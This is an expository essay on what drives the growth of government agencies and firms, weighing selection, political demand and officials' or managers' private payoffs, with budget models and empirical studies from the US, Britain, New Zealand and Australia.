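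### Selection and motive

Selection and motive answer different questions. Selection explains which organizations exist and how large a share of the total each one has, whereas motive explains why a particular organization acts as it does. Both explanations can be true of the same growth. The organization that grew by 10% a year may have done so through means-seeking, private payoff or political demand. Its growth rate explains why it ended up with 87% of the employees. It doesn't tell us where the growth rate came from. (The same two questions arise for AI models, since training selects for behavior that scores well.)

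Selection can also change which motives are common. If agencies whose officials seek private payoffs grow at 10%, and agencies whose officials care only about the mission stay the same size, most public employees will eventually work in payoff-seeking agencies, even if no official's motives change. The typical employee's agency would then grow because its officials seek private payoffs, and it would be typical because of selection.

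How much selection can explain depends on how much of their character organizations pass on to new ones. Kuipers attributed the corporate drive to survive to Darwinian selection. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent corporations go bankrupt but denies that this amounts to much evolution. Evolution builds complicated features by adding small improvements over many generations, which works only if offspring closely resemble their parents. Corporations have few offspring, and much of a corporation's character comes from senior people who cannot be in two companies at once. He compares corporations to stars. Long-lived stars are easier to find in the night sky, but they do not pass on their longevity to new stars. On this view, people design most of what is complicated about a corporation, and bankruptcy only removes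 some of the designs.

As a rough estimate, selection that removes half of a population supplies at most one bit of information, enough to answer a single yes-or-no question. The closure of 59% of Lewis's agencies supplies at most about 1.3 bits. That could be enough to favor agencies with a statute over those without, but not to produce an elaborate strategy for winning money from a legislature. If an agency has such a strategy, its staff or allies most likely worked it out.

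A reader of the essay replied that selection can have large effects without producing anything complicated. If a fast-spreading type is already present but rare, one round of selection may be enough for it to take over. Growth is a simple characteristic, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out selection as a cause of rising average growth. Organizations can also copy each other, which spreads successful practices without any corporation having offspring. But the managers doing the copying have reasons for it, so an explanation based on copying still has to account for their motives.

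### When selection alone is enough

Showing that selection alone raised the average size of organizations in a group requires the size of every organization at regular intervals, including those that opened or closed during the period. A list of current organizations is not enough, however detailed. The survivors must be no larger than before, and the organizations that closed must have been small and numerous enough to account for the whole rise. If the combined growth rate rose instead, each organization must have kept its own rate while the faster-growing ones came to make up more of the total.

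Firm registers sometimes meet the standard, but the agency data do not. Lewis had start and end dates for each agency but used budgets only from the time of its creation, so the data can't show whether it grew afterwards. The number of agencies rose steadily after 1946, so closures can't be why the federal government as a whole has grown by measures such as total spending.

Selection can explain less about a single organization. It may explain why an investigator in the county came across a library that had grown rather than one that had not, but it can't explain the nine extra people on that library's staff, because somebody decided to hire them.

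## Testing for political demand

The town council may have decided that the library should hire nine more people. Testing for political demand largely means finding out who asked whom for the expansion. An investigator can look for the earliest request in minutes, letters, testimony and election programs, and then compare what the agency asked for with what it received. If the council offered money for Sunday opening before any librarian suggested it, political demand becomes much more likely. Better evidence comes from a later period when the council's wishes change but the library's staff does not. If growth stops and restarts with elections while the librarians and the pay scheme stay the same, the council is probably the cause.

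### Requests and grants

Requests and grants are the easiest part of the record to study, because governments publish both every year. The classic study is *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), in which Otto Davis, M. A. H. Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky examined 56 US agencies outside defense between 1947 and 1963. They found that simple rules described most of the outcomes. In the simplest version, an agency's request was a fixed percentage of its previous grant, and Congress's grant was a fixed percentage of the request:

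request = β × last year's grant + random error

grant = α × request + random error

Other versions let an agency react to the previous year's cut, or let Congress react to unusual requests. The fit was close, with correlations mostly above 0.9, but most budgets change little from one year to the next, so a rule that repeated last year's figure would also fit well.

Ignoring random errors, the grant grows each year by a factor of α × β. If β is 1.10 and α is 0.95, it grows by 4.5%, but we can't tell from these values who is causing the growth. An ambitious agency may be pushing for 10% while a careful Congress holds it back. Or Congress may want growth of 4.5% and cut 5% from every request out of habit. In that case, an agency that asked for only 4.5% more would end up with 0.7% less than last year, so its officials have to ask for 10% more even if they want exactly what Congress wants.

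A change in the percentages is more informative. If α rises to 1.02 after an election while β stays at 1.10, growth increases to 12.2%, and Congress is the obvious place to look for the cause. Davis and his coauthors found such shifts, many of them in the first budgets of the Eisenhower administration, when most of the agencies' permanent staff were the same as before.

The rules may also have been specific to their period. *The Theory of the Budgetary Process* (Malachowski, Bookheimer and Lowery, 1987) covered 1948 to 1984 and reported that later research had given more weight to parties and found considerable changes in the roles of agencies and committees. Dempster and Wildavsky, two of the original authors, eventually put more weight on politics too. Their *Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process* described how short-term political and economic forces had made public sector growth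 necessary, while bureaucratic processes adapted slowly.

### Who edits the request

A further problem is that the agency may not have written the published request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development* (2024), units within an agency usually draft their own bids, which their superiors review and combine. In September the agency sends the result to the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which checks it against the president's policies and tells the agency what it may ask for. The agency can appeal, but it must rewrite its request to match the final decision, and Congress receives only the rewritten version. The requests that Davis and his coauthors used had passed through OMB's predecessor in the same way.

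A grant larger than the request may therefore mean only that Congress wanted more than the president did. Febrizio (2020), in *Budget Data Reveal Congressional Influence Over Trump's Policy Priorities*, compared requests with spending on regulatory agencies during Trump's first term. The 2018 budget proposed a 19% cut in spending on environmental and energy regulation, but that spending fell by less than 5%. The 2020 budget proposed large cuts to the service that inspects animal and plant health, but its regulatory spending rose by an estimated 29%. This gap is not evidence that the inspectors wanted less money and Congress forced it on them.

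A few agencies send their requests directly to Congress, by law or by custom. These requests are better evidence of what officials want, as are the September bids and the appeals when an investigator can obtain them. But even these reflect what officials think they can get, since an agency may not ask for something it expects to be refused.

### Miller and Moe's legislature

In Niskanen's model, officials seek the largest budget they can get and can choose any budget the legislature would accept. Miller and Moe thought this freedom odd, since in practice legislators make the final choice. They kept the budget-seeking official but had him deal with a legislative committee pursuing its own interests.

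Here is their model with invented numbers. Suppose Q units of a service are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature and cost the agency 40Q + Q² to produce. Value minus cost is 60Q − 2Q², which is highest at 15 units, the best output for society. Only the agency knows the cost. The committee pays a flat price for each unit, and the official wants the largest total budget that still covers the agency's costs.

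In the first case, the committee keeps its wishes secret and makes the official say how much the agency would supply at each price. Because the official doesn't know what the committee wants, the best strategy is to promise as much as the agency can produce at each price, which reveals the true average cost, 40 + Q. The committee then chooses 15 units at a price of 55, for a budget of 825, and the agency is exactly the right size even though the official cares only about the size of the budget.

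In the second case the committee reveals its wishes first. It will buy until one more unit is worth no more than the price, so the official knows that at any price p it will order the quantity Q at which p = 100 − 2Q. The largest budget that covers costs comes when 100 − 2Q equals 40 + Q. The agency produces 20 units at a price of 60, for a budget of 1,200.

The committee may also consist of the service's keenest supporters in the legislature. It can then offer the other members a choice between a very large budget and none, and they will accept any budget they consider even slightly better than none. But if the members with the deciding votes hardly value the service, they will refuse most of what the committee proposes.

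| How the legislature decides | Output | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Typical committee, wishes secret | 15 | 825 |
| Typical committee, wishes revealed | 20 | 1,200 |
| Committee of keen supporters, typical members hold the deciding votes | 30 | 2,100 |
| Committee of keen supporters, fairly indifferent members hold the deciding votes | 10 | 500 |

(In the last two rows, the members with the deciding votes pay a third of the budget. Typical members also receive a third of the value, (100Q − Q²)/3. For the fairly indifferent members in the last row, the service is worth only 20Q − Q²/3.)

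The official has the same motive in every row. If keen supporters take over the committee and the budget rises from 825 to 2,100, the legislature has caused the growth. To attribute the growth to ambitious officials, an investigator would need to show that their ambition or influence had increased, or that the budget would have grown less under unambitious officials.

Motives still matter in this model. If a private contractor who wants profit replaces the official, output is 10 in both of the first two rows. The model also doesn't show which row describes a real legislature. Miller and Moe called for research on that question. They noted that earlier studies had found spending committees to be frugal, which counts against the third row as a description of Congress at that time.

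### The Air Force that Truman would not pay for

In October 1949 Congress gave the US Air Force over $615 million more than President Truman had requested. Truman signed the bill but ordered the Secretary of Defense to hold the extra money in reserve. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1949), he explained that more aircraft would later require more crews, more maintenance and larger forces in the other services.

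The Air Force had asked for a larger force, the president had removed the request, and the House put part of it back. Comparing only the president's request with the grant would make it look as if the legislature had pressed money on an agency that hadn't asked for it. The Air Force's planned size was measured in "groups" of 30 to 75 aircraft each, and its leaders had wanted 70 groups since at least 1946. In 1948, when the Secretary of Defense had settled on 55, TIME reported that Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington and General Carl Spaatz had told a Senate committee that anything less than 70 would be inadequate. Truman's budget for 1950 then provided for 48. In his budget message of January 1949, he described the amounts as his own judgment of the minimum after a review of each agency's plans. *U.S. House Decides to Enlarge Air Force* reported that the House voted in March to authorize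 70 groups anyway.

The Air Force's size is better evidence. It had 59 groups at the start of 1949, according to *Size of United States Air Force of Great Import*, a news report from that May. By June 1950 it was down to 48, and the Gisborne Herald's *U.S. Cannot Keep 70-Group Air Force* (1950) quoted Truman as still opposed to a force the country couldn't pay for. So the Air Force shrank while its leaders were asking for it to grow. The Korean War began a few days later, and within two years the Air Force had more than 70 groups. Its leaders' wishes can't explain the timing because they had hardly changed, while politicians had become willing to pay for a larger force. But the war had also made a larger Air Force more useful for its mission, so the growth after 1950 doesn't separate political demand from means-seeking.

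Later presidents have also held back money, though less openly. The political scientist Kevin Angell compared presidents' requests with what Congress granted and what agencies spent, using data up to 2018. He told Grossmann (2025), in *Who now directs spending*, that if two parts of the government receive the same grant but the president requested a dollar less for one of them, that one will spend about 40 cents less. Angell found this effect in programs that Congress funds year by year, but not in those where the law sets a formula for eligibility. An investigator should therefore look at spending as well as grants. Angell could not tell whether presidents gave orders, officials guessed what presidents wanted, or presidents appointed people who agreed with them. If appointments were the cause, the agency's leadership changed along with the president's wishes, and the comparison does not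 fully separate the effects of the two.

### Immigration enforcement and the cuts of 2025

Spending on the two main US border and immigration agencies has risen under every recent president, but at very different rates. Febrizio gives inflation-adjusted increases of 111% from 2001 to 2009 (about 10% a year), 15% from 2009 to 2017 (about 2% a year), and 20% from 2017 to 2020 (about 6% a year). An agency's employees have much the same personal reasons to want growth under any president, so those reasons do not easily explain the differences. Political demand explains them more easily, although the September 11 attacks also gave the agencies more to do in the first period.

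A much larger increase came in July 2025, when Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) about $75 billion to spend by September 2029. Its usual budget was around $10 billion a year. In its budget request that May, the White House had asked for $175 billion for border security through the same bill. Political demand is the natural explanation, because the president had campaigned on mass deportation. ICE officials may well have wanted the money too, but they would have gained from it in any earlier year, and they received it only after an election had brought in a president and a Congress who wanted to give it. The published request doesn't show whether ICE had first asked the president for the money.

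Other agencies shrank in the same year. An executive order in March told the Secretary of Education to prepare to close the department, which had lost almost half its staff by January 2026. The administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, and the State Department took over its remaining work in July. That month Congress also cancelled about $9 billion that it had already granted, mostly for foreign aid, at the president's request. The official record clearly shows who wanted these cuts. Many of the staff clearly did not, since their unions went to court to stop them.

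The cuts are strong evidence against the idea that an agency's staff can keep it large when the president and Congress want it small, but they are little evidence of why the agencies had grown. Such an order would reduce an agency's staff just as quickly whether its officials had built it up for their own benefit or legislators had enlarged it against the officials' advice.

### When agencies create the demand

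An agency may have created the demand it appears to answer. Its officials lobby legislators, supply most of the information that legislators use, and sometimes help organize the groups that benefit from its work. If the agency did create the demand, its managers caused the growth, and the investigator has to ask again whether they wanted it for the mission or for themselves.

Control of information can raise spending a good deal even if nobody's wishes change. In the second row of the table, the flat price limits how far the official can exaggerate. Miller and Moe showed that without a flat price, an official who knows the committee's wishes can report that each level of output costs almost exactly what it is worth to the committee. The committee then buys 30 units for 2,100, when it would have paid 1,200 for 20.

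Lobbying could instead make legislators value the service more. Suppose that a campaign raises its value to them from 100Q − Q² to 120Q − Q², and that the committee keeps its wishes secret. The committee then buys 20 units for 1,200, the same as it would have bought without the campaign if it had revealed its wishes. The budget and output therefore can't show whether anyone manufactured the demand.

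Political demand for a program may come from groups that the agency helped organize decades earlier. Farm payments rose while the number of farms fell, which Wilson attributed to pressure from organized beneficiaries. But county agents, paid partly by the Department of Agriculture, had helped set up many of the local farm bureaus that formed a national federation in 1919. By the 1950s the federation could press Congress without the department's help. An investigator should therefore ask separately whether an agency helped create the demand and whether it still sustains it.

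One can start with the order of events, since demand that appears in letters and election programs before an agency's campaign is unlikely to have come from the campaign. One can also compare legislators who heard the same message. Air Force leaders made their case to both chambers, yet by Angell's account the Senate of 1949 shared Truman's preference for a smaller force and agreed that he need not spend the extra money, so lobbying was not enough by itself. Members of Congress also had their own reasons to care about aircraft, since defense contracts bring jobs to their districts.

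Another test is to look at periods when an agency's leaders argue for a smaller budget. Agency heads are expected to defend the president's budget before Congress, so during Trump's first term the head of the Environmental Protection Agency had to defend cuts to his own agency. Congress mostly declined to make them. The agency's leaders can hardly have created that demand for funding at the time, although career staff and longtime allies may have helped sustain it.

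The best evidence would come from a rule that stopped some agencies from campaigning but not similar ones. If the restricted agencies' grants kept growing as fast as the others', campaigning was probably not the source of the growth. If their grants fell behind, the gap would indicate how much of the demand the agencies had been creating.

### Customers and investors

The order of events matters for firms too. When customer demand drives growth, orders build up and prices hold or rise before the firm expands. A bakery with a queue outside, for example, opens a second shop and fills it at the old prices. If managers drive the expansion instead, the second shop opens first, and the bakery then has to cut prices or advertise heavily to find customers for it. Falling prices alone don't show that managers drove the expansion, because prices can also fall when a firm finds a cheaper way to produce.

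Whether investors are demanding an expansion can be judged by who proposes it and who resists it. Investors who want growth offer money for it and complain when managers pay out cash instead. If investors would rather have the cash but managers keep it to expand, the managers are driving the growth. A sudden change in investors' mood is a useful test because it affects many firms at once while their managers stay in place. If expansion stops across a whole industry when investors lose interest, managers' ambition alone probably didn't cause it, although ambitious managers also have to stop when they can't raise money.

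Miller and Moe remarked that a manager who maximizes sales behaves just like an official who maximizes a budget, except that the manager usually faces many buyers and the official faces one. A firm can't win over its customers by winning over a single committee, but it can advertise to them. An investigator should therefore check whether sales began to rise before advertising did.

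## Testing for private payoffs in government agencies

If closures and the sponsor's wishes don't explain why an agency grew, an investigator should ask what its officials gained from the growth. The gain is easy to identify when, for example, a head librarian's contract ties her salary to the number of people she supervises. Most officials have no such contract, but William Niskanen argued that they gain from growth anyway. Many tests for private payoffs in government start from his model.

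### Niskanen's model

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, listed what an agency head might want: salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, and an agency that is easy to manage and easy to change. He argued that a larger budget brings more of all of these, so one can treat the official as simply seeking the largest possible budget.

An agency offers its sponsor a whole program for a whole budget, unlike a shop, which sets a price per unit and lets customers decide how many to buy. If the sponsor has no other supplier and doesn't know what the program costs to produce, the official can present the offer as all or nothing. The sponsor will accept any program worth at least as much as its budget, so the official proposes the largest budget that the sponsor will accept and that still covers the agency's costs.

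In Niskanen's own example, the value of one more unit to the sponsor is 200 − Q, where Q is the number of units it already has, and the average cost of producing Q units is 75 + Q/4. A competitive industry would produce 100 units at a price of 100 each. The sponsor would pay 10,000 for units worth 15,000 to it, a gain of 5,000. The official instead offers 166.7 units for 19,444, which equals both their cost and their value to the sponsor, so the sponsor gains nothing but has no reason to refuse. The last unit is worth only 33 and adds 158 to the cost. Nobody in the agency is idle, but it produces two thirds more than the competitive industry would, and the loss on the extra units cancels the 5,000 the sponsor would have gained from the smaller program.

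Niskanen concluded in a 1971 book that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. His example supports the first claim better than the second. If the sponsor comes to value each unit by 10 more than before, the competitive industry expands from 100 units to 108, and the agency from 166.7 to 180. The agency adds more units, but both grow by 8%, and both grow because the sponsor values the output more. So, as in Miller and Moe's model, political demand can explain the growth even if Niskanen was right about officials' motives.

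Even proof that an official wanted the largest possible budget would not be proof of a private payoff. Niskanen thought that officials who care little about money and a great deal about making changes in the public interest would also seek larger budgets. According to Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, Niskanen later called some officials zealots for their agency's output, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency during his own time in government. A zealot who wants a larger budget to do more of the agency's work is means-seeking.

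### From budgets to slack

The economist David Friedman compares two officials in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. Abe has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. Friedman concludes that officials should want slack, the part of a budget above the lowest cost of producing the output, which managers can spend as they like.

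Niskanen had already made much the same change in 1975, prompted by a critique from the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger. In the revised model, an official's income and perquisites depend on both the agency's output and its slack, which Niskanen called the discretionary budget. Civil service rules stop officials from taking slack as income. Weimer explains that they take it as perquisites instead, including the easier life of a manager who doesn't check that everyone is fully occupied. They also have a reason to hide the slack, since a sponsor that knew the true costs could pay less next year.

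An official who wants only slack makes a very different offer from one who wants only a large budget. The last row below shows the result for an official who wants only slack, using Niskanen's original numbers.

| Supplier | Output | Budget | Lowest cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive industry | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Official who wants a large budget | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |
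| Official who wants slack | 83.3 | 13,194 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

Both officials are selfish and leave the sponsor with no gain, but the second official's agency produces half as much as the first's. Someone who looked for private payoffs only in excessive output would miss the second official.

### Pay and agency growth

Salary is the first payoff on Niskanen's list and the easiest to check. In *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, Johnson and Libecap (1989) found no significant positive relationship between agency growth and salaries among US federal white-collar employees. They give more detail in a later chapter, *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994). The sample was 15,000 employees in 1980 and 1985, from 45 agencies, all on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale for office workers. They estimated how pay had changed at each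 agency over the five years, after allowing for differences between the employees, and then tested whether it had risen more at the agencies that had added staff.

Only one of the many versions of the test gave a positive and statistically significant result. Even in that version, an agency would have had to double in size for its salaries to rise by 4.4% relative to those of an agency that hadn't grown. Leaving out the Department of Defense made the result statistically insignificant.

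Civil service rules limit how much employees gain when their agency grows. Raises usually apply to the whole General Schedule, whatever is happening at a particular agency. Promotion depends heavily on seniority, so many employees move up even if their agency doesn't grow, and raises within a grade are practically automatic. Agencies also hire outsiders at every grade, who compete with existing staff for any senior posts that growth creates.

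Growth of the whole federal workforce also seems to have had little effect on pay. Johnson and Libecap found no significant link between the number of General Schedule employees and their legislated raises from 1949 to 1990. Over the same period, state and local employment grew by 292% and federal employment by 63%, yet average federal pay stayed between 1.22 and 1.39 times state and local pay.

Federal employees could raise their pay without their agencies growing. Supervisors often classified posts at a higher grade than the work justified, which added about 3% to the typical salary between 1980 and 1985, beyond what Congress had authorized. Employees who wanted more money would presumably have chosen the easiest way to get it, and expanding their agency was probably not the easiest.

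The study measured agency averages, which could hide large gains from growth for a few division heads. The heads of agencies, whose motives Niskanen was modeling, are not on the General Schedule. The results also depend on how a government grades its managers, and one that did so by the number of people under them could easily produce the link that this study did not find.

Voter turnout provides some indirect evidence. Anthony Downs expected government employees to vote more than other people because their incomes depend on who wins. Johnson and Libecap report that, in 1984 and 1986, federal employees were no more likely to vote than private-sector employees of similar age, education and so on, while local government employees were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to vote. The federal result is consistent with federal employees having little to gain from growth, but it is weak evidence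 because few of them live in the districts of the legislators who oversee their agency, so their votes would do little to enlarge it.

### What senior officials say they want

Officials might want a larger agency for reasons other than pay, and researchers can ask them whether they do. Dolan (2002), in *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?*, compared the public's views on federal spending with those of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers. The executives preferred less spending than the public in most areas, including areas their own departments were responsible for.

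The survey and interviews took place in 1996 and 1997 and covered 15 programs, according to Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers. While 47% of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, fewer than 10% of the executives did. The environment and foreign aid were the only programs on which the executives favored more spending than the public did. Executives at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled, and thought public schools deserved an increase more than those programs did.

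Dolan acknowledged that the comparison with the public is imperfect. People tend to ask for more of everything when a survey takes programs one at a time, and the executives knew more about current spending and what was politically possible. Comparing the executives' views on their own programs and on other departments' programs is more useful, because the same well-informed people answered both questions. The executives did not clearly favor their own programs, as they should have if they wanted larger budgets for themselves.

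But a survey answer has no consequences for the official who gives it, and officials may know that asking for more money for their own department looks selfish. The questions were also about programs rather than offices. An executive could want less money for AIDS research, much of which goes to outside scientists, and still want ten more staff and a deputy.

The answers also don't help us choose between private payoff and means-seeking. An official devoted to curing AIDS would presumably want more money for AIDS research, just as an ambitious one would. Dolan's results count against both kinds of budget-seeking.

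### What the model implies about demand

Niskanen's model also has implications that researchers can test without knowing what officials want. One is that demand for public services should look elastic, meaning that a 1% fall in the cost per unit raises the quantity by more than 1%, so total spending rises.

In Niskanen's model, lower costs raise an agency's budget because the agency makes its sponsor an all-or-nothing offer. If the average cost in his example falls by 10 at every level of output, the agency can offer 180 units before its costs exceed what the program is worth, and its budget rises from 19,444 to 19,800. A sponsor buying by the unit from a competitive industry would buy 108 units instead of 100 and spend 9,936 instead of 10,000. The model also restricts how an agency's demand for staff can respond to wages. By 1981, empirical research on government activity supported neither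 prediction.

These predictions assume that officials want the largest budget, that the sponsor doesn't know the costs, and that the sponsor must take the whole program or none of it. If the legislature can insist on a smaller program, as in Miller and Moe's model, demand may look ordinary even though officials are as ambitious as Niskanen supposed. The failed predictions are therefore better evidence against the all-or-nothing offer than against the idea that officials want the largest budget.

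Niskanen proposed comparing agencies with private firms that do the same work, such as public and private hospitals. *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) describes a survey of such comparisons, which found that public producers were less efficient in most activities. But many of those producers charged for each unit they sold, so they were not agencies in Niskanen's sense. A later review of the same studies found that efficiency depended on whether a producer faced competition, not on who owned it.

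### Officials who prefer a small office

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy kept the assumption that officials are self-interested but changed the account of what they want. In his view, senior officials care most about the kind of work they do. They like advising ministers on policy in a small office close to the center of power, and they dislike routine management. He therefore expected them to try to move the delivery of services to other bodies, even if this takes away most of their staff and budget. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping.

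He also had reasons for thinking that senior officials gain little from a large budget. As Dollery and Hamburger explain, senior officials do most of the work of arguing for more money, but the benefits go disproportionately to their juniors. Much of the money may also leave the agency. Dunleavy separated an agency's core budget, which pays for its own operations, from its program budget, which also includes money it passes on to others. If more people claim benefits, a welfare department's program budget can double without its officials getting any more assistants.

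If Dunleavy is right, officials seeking private payoffs can shrink their own agency, and the US Department of Agriculture's attempt to transfer the food stamp program to another agency may have been a case of this "bureau-shaping".

One detailed test came from Britain, where the Next Steps reforms began moving much of the delivery of government services into separate agencies in 1988. For *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments. They reasoned that if Dunleavy's model explained the reforms, senior officials should have preferred policy work to management, encouraged the creation of the agencies, and ended up with less management to do.

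The interviews gave little support to any of these claims. Some officials preferred policy work, but others liked management or wanted a mixture. The pressure for reform came from politicians, above all the prime minister, and many officials took little notice at first because they expected the plan to fade like earlier ones. Some in the Home Office opposed losing direct control of the prisons. Over 80% of those interviewed thought that permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in each department, had done more management work since the reforms, and none thought they had done more policy work. One permanent secretary said that policy had fallen from about half of his time to less than 30%.

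The third finding is the least damaging to Dunleavy's model, since officials may have wanted less management and misjudged what the reforms would bring. The evidence about who started the reforms is more damaging. Keith Dowding and Oliver James defended the model in *Analysing Bureau-Shaping Models* (2004). Marsh, Richards and Smith replied in *Understanding and explaining civil service reform* (2004), accusing them of ignoring the interviews because of a narrow idea of what counts as data. Interviews seem a poor way to learn about selfish motives, which few people will admit to, but they are a better way to learn who proposed what. On that question, ministers' memoirs agree with the officials.

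New Zealand offers a closer comparison, because two departments faced the same reform at the same time. In 1996 a new coalition government agreed to combine the payment of benefits with help in finding work. The Department of Social Welfare did almost exactly what bureau-shaping predicts. Its senior managers had wanted for years to be rid of its services, and Shaw, in *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under*, describes how it argued strongly for putting the two functions in a separate organization. The department had 5,980 staff in June 1997. By late 1999, after it had also given up child protection, the policy ministry that replaced it had fewer than 200.

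The Department of Labour, by contrast, fought to keep its employment service but lost it, along with 1,294 of its 2,196 staff. Its senior officials believed that policy advice gets worse when advisers have no contact with the people delivering the service. This could be a genuine concern for the mission or a respectable argument for keeping a large department, but in neither case did they prefer a small office. So even within one government, senior officials had different views on how large their departments should be.

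Ministers had the final say over both departments. Officials at Social Welfare conceded that they probably couldn't have got their way if the coalition hadn't already promised the merger. In 2001 a new government put policy and delivery back together, apparently without asking its officials. Shaw also points out that junior and senior employees have different interests. Moving services elsewhere may give the head of a department more interesting work while threatening a clerk's job.

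### Budgets and bureau-shaping in Australia

Dollery and Hamburger tested Niskanen's and Dunleavy's models on the whole Australian federal budget sector from 1982–83 to 1991–92. If officials in every agency could enlarge it, as Niskanen expected, most agencies should have grown. If officials were reshaping their agencies as Dunleavy expected, many small policy units should have split off from the agencies that delivered services.

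Agencies that lasted the whole decade tended to grow. Their average staff, excluding the ten largest and ten smallest agencies, rose from 317 to 371, or 17%. But staff in the budget sector as a whole fell from 248,138 to 230,030, mostly because the government moved some functions into separate corporations. Someone who studied only the surviving agencies might have thought Niskanen was right. There was little sign of bureau-shaping either. Of the 67 agencies created during the decade, only 15 clearly came from splitting policy work from delivery. Agencies with a high ratio of core budget to program budget, where Dunleavy thought officials would benefit most from budget-seeking, grew no faster than others.

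The pattern fitted the government's wishes better than those of officials. Labor governments held office for almost the whole period, and staff in tax, regulatory and benefit agencies increased by a third while defense and internal services shrank. Officials may still have wanted larger budgets or smaller offices, but the data show that these wishes don't explain much of what happened.

### Slack instead of size

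Officials who want slack have less reason to enlarge their agency, and they may want more slack as a country becomes richer. *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time* (Wyckoff 1990) models an official who can use the sponsor's willingness to pay for either a larger program or slack. As the sponsor's income rises, it will tolerate more of both. But slack is usually a small part of the budget, so increasing it by a given percentage costs the sponsor much less than increasing the whole budget by the same percentage. Wyckoff observed that it is easier to give the Joint Chiefs of Staff a 10% raise than to increase the Pentagon's budget by 10%. He predicted that slack would gradually take up a larger share of federal budgets.

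This prediction comes from theory and depends on what officials want. Wyckoff assumed that they don't come to prefer size over slack as the amounts available increase. John Cullis and Philip Jones had earlier modeled officials as caring only about the size of their budget, and reached the opposite conclusion, that modern agencies would have no slack.

Testing for slack is difficult because officials have good reason to hide it. In *Bureaucratic Choice and Nonoptimal Provision of Public Goods*, Hayes, Razzolini and Ross (1998) estimated how efficient Illinois municipalities were and related these scores to the municipalities' costs and the characteristics of their residents. A low score can show that a municipality gets less for the same money, but the cause may be bad management, an unusually difficult job or officials enjoying a comfortable budget. An investigator would also need to see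 where the money went, because empty posts, generous travel and staff with little to do suggest slack more strongly than a low score does.

### Promotion, status and safety from cuts

Defenders of the private-payoff theory can argue that salaries are the wrong thing to measure, because an official may expand an agency to improve their chances of promotion, to gain status among colleagues, or to have something to give up when cuts come. This is plausible, but if any possible benefit counts, no evidence could refute the theory. A researcher should therefore name the payoff first, and then find a situation in which growth no longer brings it.

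Promotion is the easiest of the three to study, and the federal pay data already provide some evidence. A higher grade brings higher pay, so if growth had led to much faster promotion, average salaries should have risen more in the agencies that grew. A better test would follow individual managers from post to post, including moves to other agencies. Comparing managers whose offices grew with those whose offices didn't would still be misleading, since able people may both enlarge their offices and win promotion. It would help to study offices that ministers enlarged for their own reasons, such as by merging two offices. If the managers who happened to be in charge later got better jobs than similar managers elsewhere, size itself probably brings promotion.

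The same mergers could be used to study status, with invitations to ministers' meetings or the rank of later jobs as a rough measure.

Safety from cuts may have become more important recently. In the 1980s, civil service rules protected most federal employees when their agency's staffing or budget changed, so they had little need of a cushion. But the recent job cuts reached every agency in GAO's figures. An investigator could compare offices within a single department, since a president's attitude to the department affects all of them, and see whether those that had grown most beforehand laid off fewer people. If they did, the investigator would still have to look at what managers gave up first, because a cushion can protect the mission as well as jobs.

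Officials can benefit from growth without having pursued it for that reason. Testing whether they did requires a case where the payoff changes while the work and the sponsor stay the same. The clearest case is a rule that ties pay to size. Suppose a ministry pays the head of a local office more once the office has 50 staff. If pay influences hiring, few offices should have 48 or 49 staff and many should have 50 or 51. Public need is very unlikely to produce such a jump at exactly 50, and so are the legislature's wishes, unless it funds offices by the same threshold. The jump would therefore be good evidence for private payoff over these other explanations, but it would explain only the last few posts in each office.

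Researchers could learn more from a rule that worked in the opposite direction. Niskanen suggested that, for a given output, the salaries of an agency's top 5% of staff should fall as its budget rises. A government could introduce this rule in some agencies and not in similar ones. If the agencies with the rule then cut their budgets without doing less work, the difference between the two groups would be a direct estimate of how much those officials' payoffs had been adding to budgets.

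## Testing for private payoffs in firms and hospitals

US federal employees gained little or no extra pay when their agencies grew, but the heads of large companies earn far more than the heads of small ones. Private payoffs are therefore a more plausible cause of growth in firms than in government. Economists call it empire building when managers seek such payoffs by expanding a firm beyond the size that serves its owners.

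The economist William Baumol argued in 1959 that managers pursue sales rather than profit, as long as profit is high enough to keep shareholders content. In 1986, Michael Jensen made a related argument about free cash flow, the cash a firm has left after funding every project worth its cost. Shareholders would do best to receive this money as dividends, but Jensen thought that managers would often spend it on poor investments and acquisitions because paying it out leaves them with less to control.

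### Pay after expansion

Large firms pay their chief executives (CEOs) more, but a CEO may not be able to get a raise by expanding the firm. If boards set pay by the firm's size when the CEO arrived and its share performance since, pay would still correlate with current size, because firms that start large mostly stay large. Yet expansion by itself would not raise the CEO's pay. Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, therefore measured growth during each CEO's tenure and controlled for the firm's initial size and shareholder returns.

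The data covered about 500 CEOs of US public companies in each year from 1997 to 2002, all with at least three years in the job. One measure of expansion was growth in the number of shares. A firm issues shares to buy other firms, finance investment or pay its staff, and reduces the number by buying shares back. New shares make the firm larger without necessarily making existing shares worth more, so this measure separates size from performance fairly well.

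CEOs of firms in the top quarter for growth in number of shares over three years earned 38% more on average than CEOs of firms in the bottom quarter, with yearly estimates between 29% and 47%. Firms had to increase their number of shares by roughly 14% to 20% to be in the top quarter, while those in the bottom quarter had cut theirs by at least 2% to 6%. CEOs also earned 22% more at firms in the top quarter for growth in sales per share than at those in the bottom quarter, and 27% more when firms were ranked by growth in assets per share.

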